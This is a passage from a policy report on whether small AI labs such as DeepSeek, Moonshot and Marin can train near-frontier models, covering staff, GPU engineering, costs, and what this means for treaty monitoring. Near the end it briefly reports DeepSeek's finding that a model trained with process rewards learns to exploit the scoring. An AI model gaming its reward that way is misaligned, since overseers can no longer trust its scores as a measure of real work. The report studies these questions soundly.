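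There is less evidence about earlier jobs at Chinese technology companies. Fuli Luo, also in the Key Team, worked on language models at Alibaba before she joined DeepSeek. Nobody seems to have published a count of others with similar jobs, and the catalog covers companies too poorly to provide one. If there were many, DeepSeek's engineers were less new to the work than Liang implies, but they still would not have learned it at the frontier, since Alibaba was also behind the American leaders.

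DeepSeek's recent hires may be different. In May 2026, *DeepSeek adds former Jane Street engineer to harness team* (Chow, 2026) reported that Cui Tianyi, formerly of the trading firm Jane Street, had joined the team that builds software for turning models into agents. DeepSeek clearly hired him for his experience, though that experience was in finance. *Humanity now stands on the eve of AGI* (Hale, 2026) reported that DeepSeek also wants to at least double every department. The 2024 staff are therefore a better test of the premise than the 2026 staff, who can also learn from the people who built V3.

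### People who left

Know-how can also spread from DeepSeek when researchers leave. Four Key Team members had left by the time of *DeepSeek-V4*: Bingxuan Wang, Chong Ruan, Daya Guo and Luo, who went on to lead the development of the phone maker Xiaomi's MiMo models. Four departures in a little over two years is a low rate, given that rivals must all have read DeepSeek's author lists and could see whom to recruit. But DeepSeek had named one of the four, Guo, as a core contributor.

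Junior researchers also move between labs. Haoyu Lu, a doctoral student at Renmin University in Beijing, worked on DeepSeek-VL, an early DeepSeek model that can interpret images, and later on Moonshot's Kimi-VL. Another student interned at both DeepSeek and Microsoft Research Asia. DeepSeek's hiring policy may make such moves more common, because a student still working on a doctorate can easily go to a competitor next.

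It is hard to tell how much know-how these people took with them. DeepSeek publishes its designs, so Moonshot could build on V3 without hiring anyone who had worked on it. Former employees would mainly bring what the papers leave out. Liang seems to think this is the valuable part. He said in a 2024 interview that DeepSeek loses nothing by publishing, because its protection against competitors is the know-how its staff build up together. He also said that technology has no real secrets, but that a new team needs time and money to copy it.

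If he is right, a rival gets only part of the benefit from hiring one DeepSeek engineer, and much more from hiring ten who have worked together. The departures are a poor test of this, because they were few and the people seem to have gone to different places. A better test would compare labs that hired former DeepSeek staff with labs that had similar chips and only the published papers, but nobody appears to have done this.

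A treaty that monitored only well-known AI researchers could miss people capable of training a near-frontier model. In 2023, a complete list of current and former employees of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta would have included almost none of the people who later built DeepSeek's V3. A list of everyone who had published AI research at Peking University, Tsinghua and the Chinese Academy of Sciences would have included many of them, along with thousands of people who never trained a large model. High-Flyer's chips would have been easier to notice, since at most five companies in China had as many.

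## Other small labs compared

DeepSeek might be an exception, because its parent company gave it a large cluster and three years of funding. If no other small lab had come close to the frontier, DeepSeek would be weak evidence that many people can train a near-frontier model.

Three other Chinese start-ups, Moonshot, Zhipu and MiniMax, have also built models fairly close to the best ones. MiniMax's staff is the easiest to count because the company is publicly listed. It had 385 employees in September 2025, according to Deep News' *Another AI Unicorn Rushes for Hong Kong IPO* (2025). Nearly 74 percent of them, about 285 people, worked in research and development. By the end of June 2026 it had 568 full-time employees, according to its *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026).

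The figures for Zhipu and Moonshot are less reliable. Caixin Global's *Zhipu AI Seeks Up to $640 Million in Hong Kong IPO* (2025) reports that Zhipu cut its staff from nearly 1,000 to about 800 by mid-2025, but the number comes from an AI-generated timeline that gives the wrong year for Zhipu's stock market listing. Moonshot is private, and KrASIA's *Moonshot AI sees overseas revenue surge as Kimi K2.5 gains traction abroad* puts its team at about 300 people. Moonshot's chief executive, Yang Zhilin, worked with Google Brain and Meta's research lab around the time of his doctorate, according to LabIndex's *Moonshot AI*.

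Two American teams are much smaller. Marin, an open research project that began at Stanford University, has ten full-time staff, according to Hall (2026, *Marin 535B-A23B launch note*). Its largest model finished pre-training on November 5, 2026, after 18 trillion tokens (Dial, 2026, *Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B*). Arcee, a start-up of about 30 people, says it spent about $20 million on its Trinity models, including salaries. It trained the largest, which has 13 billion active parameters, on 17 trillion tokens.

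| Lab | Technical staff | Compute or cost of main model | Where the leaders or staff came from | Best recent model | Lag | Sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 465 | 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP | Chinese universities and High-Flyer | V4-Pro | 2.2 to 8 months | DeepSeek, yaroslavvb, CAISI |
| Moonshot | Unknown, about 300 employees in all | Unknown | Chief executive had worked with Google Brain and Meta | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 days | KrASIA, LabIndex, Raschka |
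| Zhipu | Unknown, about 800 employees in all | Unknown | Tsinghua University | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months in hacking, otherwise unknown | Caixin Global, Barry |
| MiniMax | About 285 in 2025 | Unknown | Founder from SenseTime, a Chinese AI company | M3 | Unknown | Deep News, MiniMax |
| Mistral | Unknown | Unknown | Founders from Google DeepMind and Meta | Large 4 | Unknown | Fletcher and Khan |
| Arcee | Unknown, about 30 employees in all | 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP | Unknown | Trinity Large | Unknown | Arcee |
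| Marin | 10 full-time | 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP | Stanford University | Marin 535B | Unknown | Hall, Dial |

The compute column has the most gaps, but MiniMax's accounts show how one small lab spends its money. In the first half of 2026, MiniMax spent $296.9 million on research and development, and $68.9 million on pay for all its employees. So even if every employee was a researcher, at least $228 million of that research and development spending went on something other than pay. MiniMax attributes the growth in this spending since 2025 mainly to the cost of renting cloud computing for training.

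### Moonshot's recovery

Moonshot is the small lab closest to the frontier. Its Kimi K3, from July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters and scored just below OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on many benchmarks, according to *Kimi K3 Reveals How A Giant Frontier AI Model Works*.

Moonshot often says it uses about 1 percent of the computing power available to larger competitors, though KrASIA doesn't specify which competitors or how Moonshot worked this out. The figure is plausible, since 1 percent of the $50 billion that OpenAI has committed to computing for 2026 would be $500 million, and Moonshot had raised over $2.7 billion by March. Pandaily's *MiniMax Launches IPO, Set to List on HKEX on January 9* reports a similar claim from MiniMax, that it operates at roughly 1 percent of OpenAI's costs. But by Denain and Wu's figures, MiniMax's spending on research computing in the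 year to September 2025 was nearly 3 percent of what OpenAI spent in 2024. So "a few percent" is probably a safer description of both companies.

Moonshot's disclosures point to Nvidia chips made for export to China and chips from a second, unnamed supplier, according to James (2026) in *China's 2.8-trillion-parameter Kimi K3 beats Claude Fable 5 in Frontend Code Arena*.

Moonshot's success looked much less likely in early 2025. It had been spending tens of millions of yuan a month on advertising when DeepSeek suddenly became famous. At Moonshot's next annual meeting, almost every question from employees was about DeepSeek, according to Liu (2026). Moonshot changed course that year and began publishing its models' weights with Kimi K2 in July.

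Moonshot had the money to do this. It had 40 employees when it raised its first $60 million, and Alibaba led a $1 billion round in February 2024, according to Surf Wiki. A survey of small labs in the spring of 2025 might reasonably have put Moonshot among those that had fallen behind, and with less money it might have stayed behind.

### Ten people and a 535-billion-parameter model

Marin is the best evidence of how few people can complete a large training run. David Hall and Percy Liang started it in 2024 with chips lent by Google, and their first model matched or beat Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on 16 of 19 tests. Their next model had 32 billion parameters, and the project still had only one full-time employee. Google could take back the chips at any time during the run, and the training loss kept spiking. The team finished the model, but Hall concluded that one person was not enough to look after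 a run of that size.

The nonprofit Open Athena took over Marin in 2025 and paid for more staff. A foundation run by Nvidia's head, Jensen Huang, and his wife donated the computing for the 535-billion-parameter model, according to Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026). The team got 768 Nvidia GB200 chips in July 2026 and had about 25 days to prepare, which included moving all its software from Google's chips to Nvidia's. Training started in mid-August and ended almost four weeks before the planned date of December 1.

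By Hall's account, the run was almost boring. The software recovered from hardware failures by itself, so nobody had to set up an alarm to wake the on-call engineer. Hall missed most of the preparations because of a family vacation and then a long illness, but the project barely slowed down. One colleague who worked on both the data and the low-level code had joined only weeks before the launch.

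The calm run depended on a lot of earlier work. Marin had already trained two mixture-of-experts models with about 10²³ FLOP each, and neither had a single loss spike. Dial spent the month before the launch looking for unforeseen problems. One bug appeared about once in 10,000 steps, and only in one run out of ten. Another fault was invisible at the planned learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the parameters) but caused growing instability when the team raised the rate by a fifth. The team also trained four small models to predict how the large one would behave, using about 1 percent of the final run's compute, according to Huxiu's *斯坦福大学启动Marin项目，训练5350亿参数大模型并全程公开训练过程* (2026).

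The model took about three quarters as much compute as DeepSeek-V3:

6 × 23 billion × 18 trillion ≈ 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP

Over 80 days, that works out to roughly a fifth of the chips' usual peak speed, compared with 35 percent for DeepSeek's V3. So a team of ten could do the run, but much less efficiently than DeepSeek's 150 researchers and engineers. Ten is also a minimum count, because other researchers at Stanford have worked on Marin's models and outsiders have recently started to contribute.

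Marin is further behind in post-training. In *Post-Training in the Open*, Feuer (2026) estimates that Snowball, a smaller Marin model with 67 billion parameters, is 9 to 15 months behind open-weight models of its size. Snowball performs about as well as GPT-OSS, an open-weight model that OpenAI released in August 2025. GPT-OSS was not at the frontier even then, so Snowball must be well over a year behind the best models. The 535-billion-parameter model may do better, but it needs post-training before anyone can compare it fairly.

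Feuer blames immature open reinforcement-learning software and a shortage of good public training data. Other start-ups get around these problems by buying data from brokers and hiring large engineering teams. This suggests that pre-training a model takes fewer people than making it competitive, so the minimum team size depends on which of the two a lab wants to do.

Pre-training alone might be enough to violate a treaty that limits compute. Marin's and Arcee's runs would both have exceeded the 10²⁴ FLOP limit in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty.

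### Veterans who fell behind

Mistral's founders had the experience at leading labs that DeepSeek's staff lacked, and the company released a well-regarded model within months of starting up in 2023. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) includes a timeline of key open-weight releases, which lists two Mistral models from 2023 and none since. After 2023, it lists DeepSeek three times, Zhipu four times and Moonshot twice. The timeline is one researcher's selection, and Mistral still trains large models, but the founders' experience seems to have helped the company start quickly without giving it a lasting lead.

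Other veterans gave up competing on their own and joined large companies in 2024. David Luan took most of Adept's technical team to Amazon. Microsoft hired most of the staff of Inflection, a start-up led by a co-founder of DeepMind, and the founders of Character.AI went back to Google. The three start-ups had raised roughly $2 billion in total.

These examples are hand-picked, and most of the labs in the table are there because they succeeded, so the table can't show how often such teams fail. If a hundred teams try something and five succeed, the success rate among those five is still 100%. This selection effect makes the task look easier than it is.

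A fairer count starts with a list from before the results were known. Investors called a group of Chinese start-ups the "AI tigers", a nickname mentioned in the encyclopedia entry *Moonshot AI*. In 2024 the usual list had six names, and by 2026 they had done very differently:

- Moonshot, Zhipu and MiniMax had models fairly close to the frontier.
- StepFun, whose founder came from Microsoft, had kept training its own models, but it is unclear how far behind they were.
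- 01.AI had stopped pre-training its largest models, and Baichuan had turned to medical AI.

Three of the six labs kept up, or four if StepFun counts. The success rate among all labs that tried is probably lower, because investors had picked these six from a much larger field.

DeepSeek was not one of the tigers. Adding it would raise the count to four out of seven but would bring back the selection effect, since the only reason to add it is that it succeeded. Investors had mostly overlooked DeepSeek, the best-known small lab, so a government guessing which labs to watch might overlook the next one too.

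The failures are stronger evidence about money than about know-how. Luan, for example, left for lack of computing power, not skill. Engineers also keep what they learned when a lab gives up. A lab's failure therefore leaves fewer organizations that can train a near-frontier model, but there may be more people who know how.

### What the successful labs have in common

All the labs near the frontier had thousands of chips or the money to rent them. DeepSeek started with its parent company's cluster, and MiniMax rents chips from cloud companies.

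They also have backers willing to wait for a profit. MiniMax lost $358 million in the first half of 2026 on revenue of $116.6 million. It had $1.3 billion in cash, enough for just over two years at its adjusted rate of loss, and was already preparing to sell shares in mainland China, according to China Daily's *MiniMax prepares for A-share launch* (2026). Zhipu set out to raise about $4 billion in July 2026, partly for research, according to The Standard's *China's Zhipu AI launches US$4 billion Hong Kong shares offering* (2026).

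Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) argues that money matters more than skill here. It describes talent as abundant and expects the labs that can keep paying to keep up. It also predicts that Chinese labs might have trouble raising money by late 2026, which would show up in their models three to nine months later. DeepSeek's $16 billion round in the autumn suggests that the trouble hasn't reached the strongest labs yet. The claim about talent is harder to assess because the article doesn't say how many people the labs have.

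Each lab also had a few leaders with relevant experience, but they had rarely trained a frontier model. MiniMax's Yan Junjie had been a vice president at SenseTime, where he led work on deep-learning software. Zhipu grew out of Tsinghua, and Moonshot's founders were schoolmates there. Moonshot is a partial exception to the premise that small labs did not learn from the leading labs, because Yang had worked with Google Brain and Meta. But he did that work years before models approached their present size, so he can't have learned there how to run a project like Kimi K3.

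The labs differ most in size. Zhipu had roughly 80 times as many employees as Marin has full-time staff, and it may be too big to count as a small lab. Part of the difference comes from what the companies sell. Zhipu and MiniMax need people to look after customers, and MiniMax also makes video, speech and music models.

### How many organizations have come close

Moonshot, DeepSeek and Zhipu, all small labs, came within six months of the frontier in 2026 on the most generous published measures. Zhipu's GLM-5.2 was 3.4 months behind, according to yaroslavvb. MiniMax may be a fourth such lab, because yaroslavvb names it among those whose releases narrowed the gap, but there is no separate figure for it.

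Among larger organizations, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google set the frontier, and Alibaba and Amazon have each come within six months of it on at least one broad index. This brings the total to eight organizations, or nine with MiniMax. Adding xAI and Meta would probably make it eleven.

Fewer small labs come close to the frontier on stricter tests. By Epoch AI's scores, Moonshot was the only small lab to release a model in 2026 that was less than six months behind the frontier, although DeepSeek-V4-Pro had no score. *How far behind are open models?* puts even the best open-weight models 8 to 10 months behind on private tests. Epoch AI found they were about seven months behind on a test of reasoning about photos of half-built IKEA furniture, so no small lab that publishes its weights has come within six months on the private tests or the furniture test.

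All four small labs have probably come within twelve months of the frontier, so the wider count is also about nine to eleven organizations. It could be higher, because it is uncertain how far behind Mistral, StepFun and Arcee are. The two counts may be similar because labs that fall further behind tend to stop competing on general ability. Lambert expects competition to push many small and mid-sized developers into specialized models or other businesses.

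These labs depend on each other to some extent. Moonshot based Kimi K2 on DeepSeek's published design, and Alibaba led large investments in both Moonshot and MiniMax, although it competes with them. Lambert observes that Chinese labs often build on one another's work. But each lab needed its own engineers to carry out its training runs, so each counts as a separate capable team.

All four are also in China, so they are good evidence that the skill exists there outside the largest companies, but much weaker evidence about other countries. Marin and Arcee show that small American teams can complete a large training run, and Mistral shows the same for France, but none of the three has a measured lag of less than a year.

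## Low-level engineering as the scarce skill

All the labs near the frontier had thousands of chips, but they didn't get equal amounts of work out of them. Marin's chips ran at about a fifth of their usual peak speed and DeepSeek's at about a third. Perhaps the best small labs have engineers who can push chips and networks close to their limits, and other labs don't. Zhao, Deng and colleagues (2025), who are DeepSeek engineers, make a similar point in *Insights into DeepSeek-V3*, writing that designing software and hardware together levels the playing field for smaller teams. If they are right, a treaty may most need to track programmers whom few AI researchers have heard of.

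### Why chips sit idle

Training consists mostly of multiplying large grids of numbers, called matrices, which the chip has to fetch from its memory before it can work on them. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* explains that multiplying two matrices with d rows and d columns takes about 2d³ operations but only about 3d² memory transfers. With 10,000 rows, the chip does about 6,700 operations for each number it moves. With 100 rows it does only about 67, and the memory may be too slow to keep up. Engineers who spread a model over more chips have to cut its matrices into smaller pieces, so they run into this problem sooner.

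The chips also have to exchange results over links much slower than their own memory. V3's mixture-of-experts design saves arithmetic but adds to this traffic. By Zhao and colleagues' count, V3 takes about 250 billion operations per training token, compared with 2,448 billion for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. But in almost all of V3's 61 layers, each token's data has to travel to the chips that hold its experts and back. Nvidia's *Optimizing Communication for Mixture-of-Experts Training with Hybrid Expert Parallel* estimates that this communication could take more than half of the training time without optimization. So a lab that copied the design but had poor communication code would lose much of the benefit.

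DeepSeek's H800 chips made the problem worse. Their links within a server have less than half the capacity of the H100's, and the network between servers is about four times slower than the H800's links.

### How DeepSeek kept its chips busy

DeepSeek did most of V3's multiplications with 8-bit numbers instead of the usual 16-bit ones. The chip can multiply 8-bit numbers about twice as fast, and they take up half the memory. But eight bits allow only 256 different values, so rounding errors can ruin a training run. DeepSeek reduced these errors by giving each small group of numbers its own scaling factor. Suppose a format can store only whole numbers from −100 to 100. If 90 and 0.3 share a scaling factor, 0.3 rounds to zero. If 0.3 is in a separate group, the software can multiply that group by 100, store 30, and divide by 100 later. DeepSeek used groups of 128 for the intermediate results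 and blocks of 128 by 128 for the parameters.

The H800 also loses precision when it adds up many 8-bit products, because it keeps only 13 binary digits after the point. In one test in DeepSeek's V3 report, this caused errors of almost 2 percent. The engineers moved the running totals to a more precise part of the chip after every 128 products. They tried the whole method on models with 16 billion and 230 billion parameters before using it on V3, and accuracy stayed within 0.25 percent of 16-bit training. The V3 report doesn't give the time saved, but the speedup was at most a factor of two, since some of the work stayed in longer formats.

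The next technique lets chips calculate while data is moving between them. DeepSeek divided V3's layers among 16 groups of chips, which work like stations on an assembly line. Training text passes forward through the stations to produce predictions, and the calculation then runs backward through them to work out adjustments to the parameters. In a simple schedule, the last stations sit idle at the start, and every station waits while data is on its way. DeepSeek's schedule, called DualPipe, feeds text in from both ends of the line. Each chip can then calculate on one batch while the network carries data for another, but the chips have to store two copies of the parameters.

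The V3 report puts the ratio of computation to communication at about one to one, so fully overlapping the two would halve their combined time. In the 19.9-second training step that Zhao and colleagues break down, the chips ran forward and backward passes side by side for 14.0 seconds, but still spent 2.1 seconds, about a tenth of the step, waiting for work.

Moving data also takes up part of the chip itself. DeepSeek's communication code reserves 20 of an H800's 132 processing units, or 15 percent, to direct traffic so that the rest can keep calculating. DeepSeek's engineers wrote this code by hand, partly in a language close to the chip's own instructions. They also changed the model to suit the network. V3's router picks a token's eight experts from at most four servers. The software sends the token over the slow network once per server, then copies it to the other chips there over the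 faster links. This halves the slow traffic for a token whose experts would otherwise have been on eight servers.

V3's compressed attention memory matters mostly after pre-training. While a model writes an answer, it stores some intermediate results for every earlier token to avoid recalculating them. V3 stores about 70 kilobytes per token, compared with 516 for Llama 3.1 405B. For a text of 100,000 tokens, that is about 7 gigabytes instead of 52. This makes the finished model much cheaper to run and speeds up reinforcement learning, in which the model generates huge numbers of answers to learn from.

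Each expert must also receive about the same amount of text. If the experts on one chip receive 1.5 times the average, the other chips have to wait for it and waste about a third of their time. Developers usually add a penalty for imbalance to the training objective, but a strong penalty makes the model worse. DeepSeek instead adjusted the scores the router uses to choose experts, slightly lowering those of overloaded experts and raising those of underused ones after every training step. The V3 report gives no figure for hours saved, but in tests on smaller models this method gave better results on most benchmarks than the usual penalty.

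### How close V3 came to the limit

Utilization is the share of a chip's rated speed that goes into useful arithmetic. V3's pre-training compute, spread over 2.66 million chip-hours, comes to about 340 trillion operations per second per chip, or 35 percent of the H800's rated speed with 16-bit numbers. The rated speed with 8-bit numbers is about twice as high, so measured against that, utilization is 17 percent. DeepSeek mixed formats, so the actual maximum speed was somewhere between the two rated speeds.

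DeepSeek's own figure is 385 trillion, or 39 percent of the 16-bit speed. It is higher than the rule-of-thumb estimate because DeepSeek counts 250 billion operations per token, while the rule gives 6 × 37 billion = 222 billion. Most of the extra 28 billion operations relate each token to earlier text. Zhao and colleagues report that the cluster processed 272.8 billion tokens a day. At that speed, 14.8 trillion tokens take 54 days, or 2.67 million chip-hours, almost exactly what DeepSeek said it used.

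These figures all come from DeepSeek, but Nvidia has since reached a similar speed. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) reports 368 trillion operations per second per chip for a model of V3's design on 1,024 H100s. That makes DeepSeek's claim more credible. It also reflects well on DeepSeek's engineers, since Nvidia, which makes the chips, was slightly slower more than a year later, even with faster links between chips.

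Even so, V3's chips spent much of their time on something other than multiplication. *DeepGEMM*, DeepSeek's package for multiplying matrices, reaches up to 1,550 trillion operations per second on an H800, or 78 percent of the chip's peak 8-bit speed, when it runs a single multiplication on matrices of a favorable size. Communication, memory transfers and steps that need higher-precision numbers account for most of the gap between that and the 17 percent V3 reached in training.

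### Evidence that the skill is scarce

Some labs with far more chips seem to use them inefficiently. xAI has about 500,000 Nvidia chips, but its utilization was about 11 percent, according to an internal memo reported by The Information. A researcher at a competitor called that appallingly low, though he or she said most of xAI's competitors found it hard to get past 40 percent. If hundreds of engineers on the job market could fix the problem, xAI could presumably have hired some.

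The 11 percent figure may exaggerate the problem. SemiAnalysis' *Model FLOPs utilization* notes that chips generating text for users have low utilization because they spend most of their time fetching data. If the memo's average included those chips, it is a less reliable measure of how well xAI trains models. Large clusters are also harder to keep busy than small ones, and xAI's is more than 200 times as large as the one DeepSeek used for V3.

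Other large companies have much higher utilization. Digital Citizen's *xAI reportedly uses only a small part of its huge NVIDIA GPU* puts it at about 43 percent for Meta and 46 percent for Google. Companies may measure utilization differently, but both figures are above V3's 35 to 39 percent, so small labs aren't the only ones with this skill.

DeepSeek's history suggests that engineers need years of practice to learn low-level engineering. *Fire-Flyer AI-HPC* (An, Bi and colleagues, 2024) describes how High-Flyer built its cluster of 10,000 A100 chips. To save money, the engineers chose a cheaper version of the chip with weaker connections, and a network with 122 switches instead of the 1,320 that Nvidia's standard design would have needed. The result was about 83 percent as fast in matrix multiplication tests, at about half the total cost. But the weaker connections forced them to write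 their own communication software, which moved some of the work of combining results to the servers' ordinary processors.

Many of the same people later worked on V3. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* shares nine of its 15 authors with the earlier paper, and six of the nine people credited on DeepEP, DeepSeek's package of communication code, are on that earlier paper too. They had already spent years getting good performance out of inferior connections when they received the H800s. This practice seems to have been the hedge fund's main contribution.

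The industry's huge pay offers are weaker evidence. Most published figures are for well-known researchers and founders, so they don't show what a specialist in chip code earns.

### Evidence that it is spreading

DeepSeek gave much of this work away. On February 24, 2025, DeepSeek (2025) announced that its "tiny team" would publish five code packages that week, all already in use in its own service. They included DeepEP, DeepGEMM, DualPipe and a program for balancing the load among experts. According to DeepSeek's *open infra index*, the core of DeepGEMM is only about 300 lines long, yet it outperforms expert-tuned code on most matrix sizes. Its short length makes it easy to study but is little indication of how long it took to develop.

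Others soon built on the code. *UEP* (Mao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that widely used programs for training and running models, including Nvidia's Megatron-LM, have adopted DeepEP. *MT DeepEP* is a version for chips made by the Chinese company Moore Threads. In April 2026, DeepSeek added code to DeepGEMM that merges the communication and arithmetic of an expert layer into one operation, and AMD now documents a version for its own chips. Good First Issue's *deepseek-ai repositories* shows that by June 2026 programmers had made about 1,300 copies of DeepEP and 1,000 of DeepGEMM on the code-sharing site GitHub. Copying a package takes one click, so most of those programmers have probably never run a large cluster.

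Some outsiders have improved on DeepSeek's work. Nvidia wrote a replacement for DeepEP that makes training a model of V3's design 14 percent faster on Nvidia's newer chips. On chips of the H100's generation, it needs four to eight processing units for communication, compared with DeepSeek's 20.

Mao and colleagues rewrote the same kind of code to also work on AMD chips and Amazon's network. They work at universities in three countries and at AMD, Amazon and Broadcom, except for one independent researcher. On 16 servers with AMD chips, their software trained V3's design up to 45 percent faster than AMD's own framework. This shows that people who have never worked at a frontier lab can do the work well, but also that a major chip maker had left a lot of speed unused on its own hardware, which would be strange if the skill were common.

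Using good code is easier than writing it, and most labs only need to use it. A team starting today can download Megatron Core and Nvidia's settings for V3, and might get close to DeepSeek's speed without inventing anything. It would still need engineers who can adapt the software to a different model or network and find out why one server is slow.

### AI systems that write chip code

AI agents can now write some kernels, the small programs that run on a chip. An expert tunes a kernel by measuring where time goes, fixing the slowest part and measuring again. In *Agentic Kernel Optimization*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2026) had agents do this without any hand-written chip code. They entered a 2026 contest based on FlashInfer, a library of fast kernels for language models. Their agents' kernel for a mixture-of-experts layer was 1.71 times as fast as FlashInfer's, compared with 1.68 times for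 the best entry in the track where agents only assisted.

Other groups got good results on a wider range of tasks. *CUDA Agent* (2026) describes a model trained with reinforcement learning to write kernels. On a standard test, its code was faster than that of the automatic compiler in PyTorch, a common framework for AI programs, on all the tasks at the two easier levels and 92 percent of those at the hardest. That compiler is easier to beat than a human expert, but *Making LLMs Optimize Multi-Scenario CUDA Kernels Like Experts* (2026) reports that agents also surpassed some hand-tuned commercial libraries, including in scientific computing.

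Some of the experts' know-how is also becoming software. The system in *Optimizing CUDA like a Human* (2026) uses small programs that encode experts' rules of thumb and turn raw measurements from the chip into written advice for the agent. In *Kernel Forge*, Brodsky (2026) points out that most earlier tools tested kernels in isolation and left programmers to fit the results back into their models. His tool, on which he is the sole author, works on complete, unmodified models.

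A faster kernel speeds up only its own part of the work. If expert layers take a third of the total time, making them 1.71 times as fast shortens the whole job by 14 percent. None of these results involved keeping thousands of chips busy together, which was the hardest part of V3. Kernel work also suits agents unusually well because a computer can check in seconds whether a new version is correct and faster. By contrast, faults in a large cluster, like the rare bug that Marin found, can take days of chip time to reproduce.

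Agents can handle larger systems when people give them good tests. *Rewriting Prime Agent in Rust* (Thomas, Müller and Karten, 2026) describes how the small lab Prime Intellect used more than 2,000 agents to rewrite its coding software in another programming language in two weeks. People mainly set up the checks. This was ordinary software, not code for a training cluster. But the agents ran on GLM-5.3, which anyone can download, so a secret project could use the same help without asking an AI company. Such a project probably needs fewer human specialists than it once did, and the number is still falling.

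### What a lab without the skill would lose

The table shows what V3's pre-training would have required at different utilization rates, measured against the 16-bit speed and priced at $2 per chip-hour.

| Utilization | Roughly the rate of | Chip-hours | Cost | Time on 2,048 chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 46% | Google | 2.0 million | $4.0 million | 41 days |
| 35% | DeepSeek | 2.7 million | $5.3 million | 54 days |
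| 20% | Marin | 4.6 million | $9.2 million | 94 days |
| 11% | xAI | 8.4 million | $16.8 million | 171 days |

At xAI's rate, DeepSeek would have paid about $11 million more, which a well-funded lab could easily afford. The delay is a bigger problem, because DeepSeek would have fallen another 117 days behind unless it could get three times as many chips. For a lab that can't buy more chips because of export controls, skill in low-level engineering may determine whether it stays near the frontier.

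A lab with enough chips can succeed even if it uses them inefficiently. If all of xAI's chips were as fast as an H800 and could work on a single run, the company could do V3's pre-training in about 17 hours, even at 11 percent utilization. Marin's run succeeded despite being inefficient. So a lab can reach the frontier without exceptional skill in low-level engineering, but doing so is expensive.

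The leading labs have stronger reasons than small labs to want these engineers. GPT-4.5's final run cost an estimated $390 million. If its utilization was 35 percent, a fall to 11 percent would have added roughly $850 million to that cost. Larger runs are also harder to keep efficient. Epoch AI calculated that, with the hardware and methods of the time, once a three-month run exceeded about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP, moving data would take longer than the arithmetic. That is about 2,000 times the compute of DeepSeek's largest known run, so a small lab is unlikely to reach that limit soon.

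In a secret project, this skill would mainly help the team avoid detection. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP, the limit in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty, would take 512 H800s about 66 days at DeepSeek's utilization and 208 days at xAI's. A team with good engineers could therefore use a third as many chips or finish in a third of the time, and either would make the run harder for inspectors to detect.

### Whether a watch list would include these engineers

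A list of people who write about AI models would now include DeepSeek's engineers, because all nine people credited on DeepEP are also on V3's author list. It would probably have missed many of them when they were learning the work. They built their cluster in 2021, but An and colleagues didn't describe it publicly until August 2024, in a paper for a supercomputing conference. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* appeared at a computer architecture conference and *UEP* at an operating systems conference. A list drawn only from the main AI conferences could easily miss people who publish in these fields, and engineers who publish nothing would be even harder to find.

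Adding the supercomputing, chip and networking conferences would help, but would also bring in thousands of people who have never worked on a language model. Many others with relevant skills work for Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom or cloud companies. DeepSeek has also kept adding people. At least four of those now credited on DeepGEMM aren't on V3's author list, so a list from December 2024 would already be out of date. Inspectors would probably do better to start with the large clusters and ask who keeps each one running.

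## Following a leader and setting the frontier

Good engineers can keep a training run efficient, but a lab also has to know which methods are worth trying in one. The weakest of the five premises in the argument from small labs is the fifth, that small labs identified these methods without depending on the leading labs' discoveries.

A frontier setter is a lab that reaches a capability first, without knowing in advance which approach will work. A fast follower reaches it after others have shown that it is possible and revealed part of the method. Cloutier and colleagues describe AI progress as a cycle in which a leading lab jumps ahead with a research advance, then other labs identify it, reverse-engineer it and catch up. In each of the three eras they study, the first model came from OpenAI or Anthropic.

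### Why following is cheaper

A lab that sets the frontier pays for many experiments that fail. In a hypothetical example, a lab has 20 possible approaches to a kind of problem that no model can solve yet, and testing each one properly costs $5 million. If exactly one works, the lab will need 10.5 tests on average to find it, which would cost $52.5 million.

But the setter can't know whether any of them works. If only one project in four succeeds, then for every success the lab also pays for three projects in which it tries all 20 approaches and finds nothing:

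setter's cost per success = $52 million + 3 × $100 million = $352 million

A follower that knows only that a leader succeeded can skip the hopeless projects, so it pays $52 million. If the leader's announcement also narrows the list to four approaches, the follower needs 2.5 tests on average:

follower's cost = 2.5 × $5 million = $12.5 million

Most of a follower's saving comes from knowing that the problem has a solution, which the leader reveals by selling the product. In practice the saving is smaller, because followers still need chips, skilled engineers and a final training run.

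Besides proof that something is possible, followers can get papers, open weights, released code, experienced staff and the outputs of stronger models. The leading American labs keep their best models' weights and most of their methods private, so followers mainly get proof of what is possible, staff and model outputs from them, and get papers, weights and code largely from other followers.

### From o1 to R1

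OpenAI announced o1, the first reasoning model, on September 12, 2024. *Learning to reason with LLMs* (OpenAI, 2024) disclosed that o1 works through a long chain of thought before it answers, and that OpenAI used large-scale reinforcement learning to teach it to do this well. The model's scores rose steadily with more training and more time to think. On AIME, a qualifying exam for the U.S. mathematics olympiad, o1 solved 74 percent of the problems with one attempt at each, compared with 12 percent for GPT-4o.

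OpenAI's announcement of o1 didn't include the training algorithm, the data or the rule for rewarding the model. OpenAI also hid o1's raw reasoning from users, and gave competitive advantage as one of its reasons. So followers knew that reasoning was worth the effort and roughly what kind of training produced it, but not what to reward.

Some public clues may have misled teams following OpenAI. Cloutier and colleagues mention that OpenAI had published a paper on process rewards, which score each step of a solution, and had hired Noam Brown, whose poker programs searched ahead through possible moves. DeepSeek tried both process rewards and a search method and abandoned both. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which maps how research projects developed, includes DeepSeek's reasons. DeepSeek found it hard to define a single step of general reasoning or judge whether one was correct,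 and a model trained with process rewards learns to exploit the scoring. The search method needed another model to guide it, and that model was hard to train.

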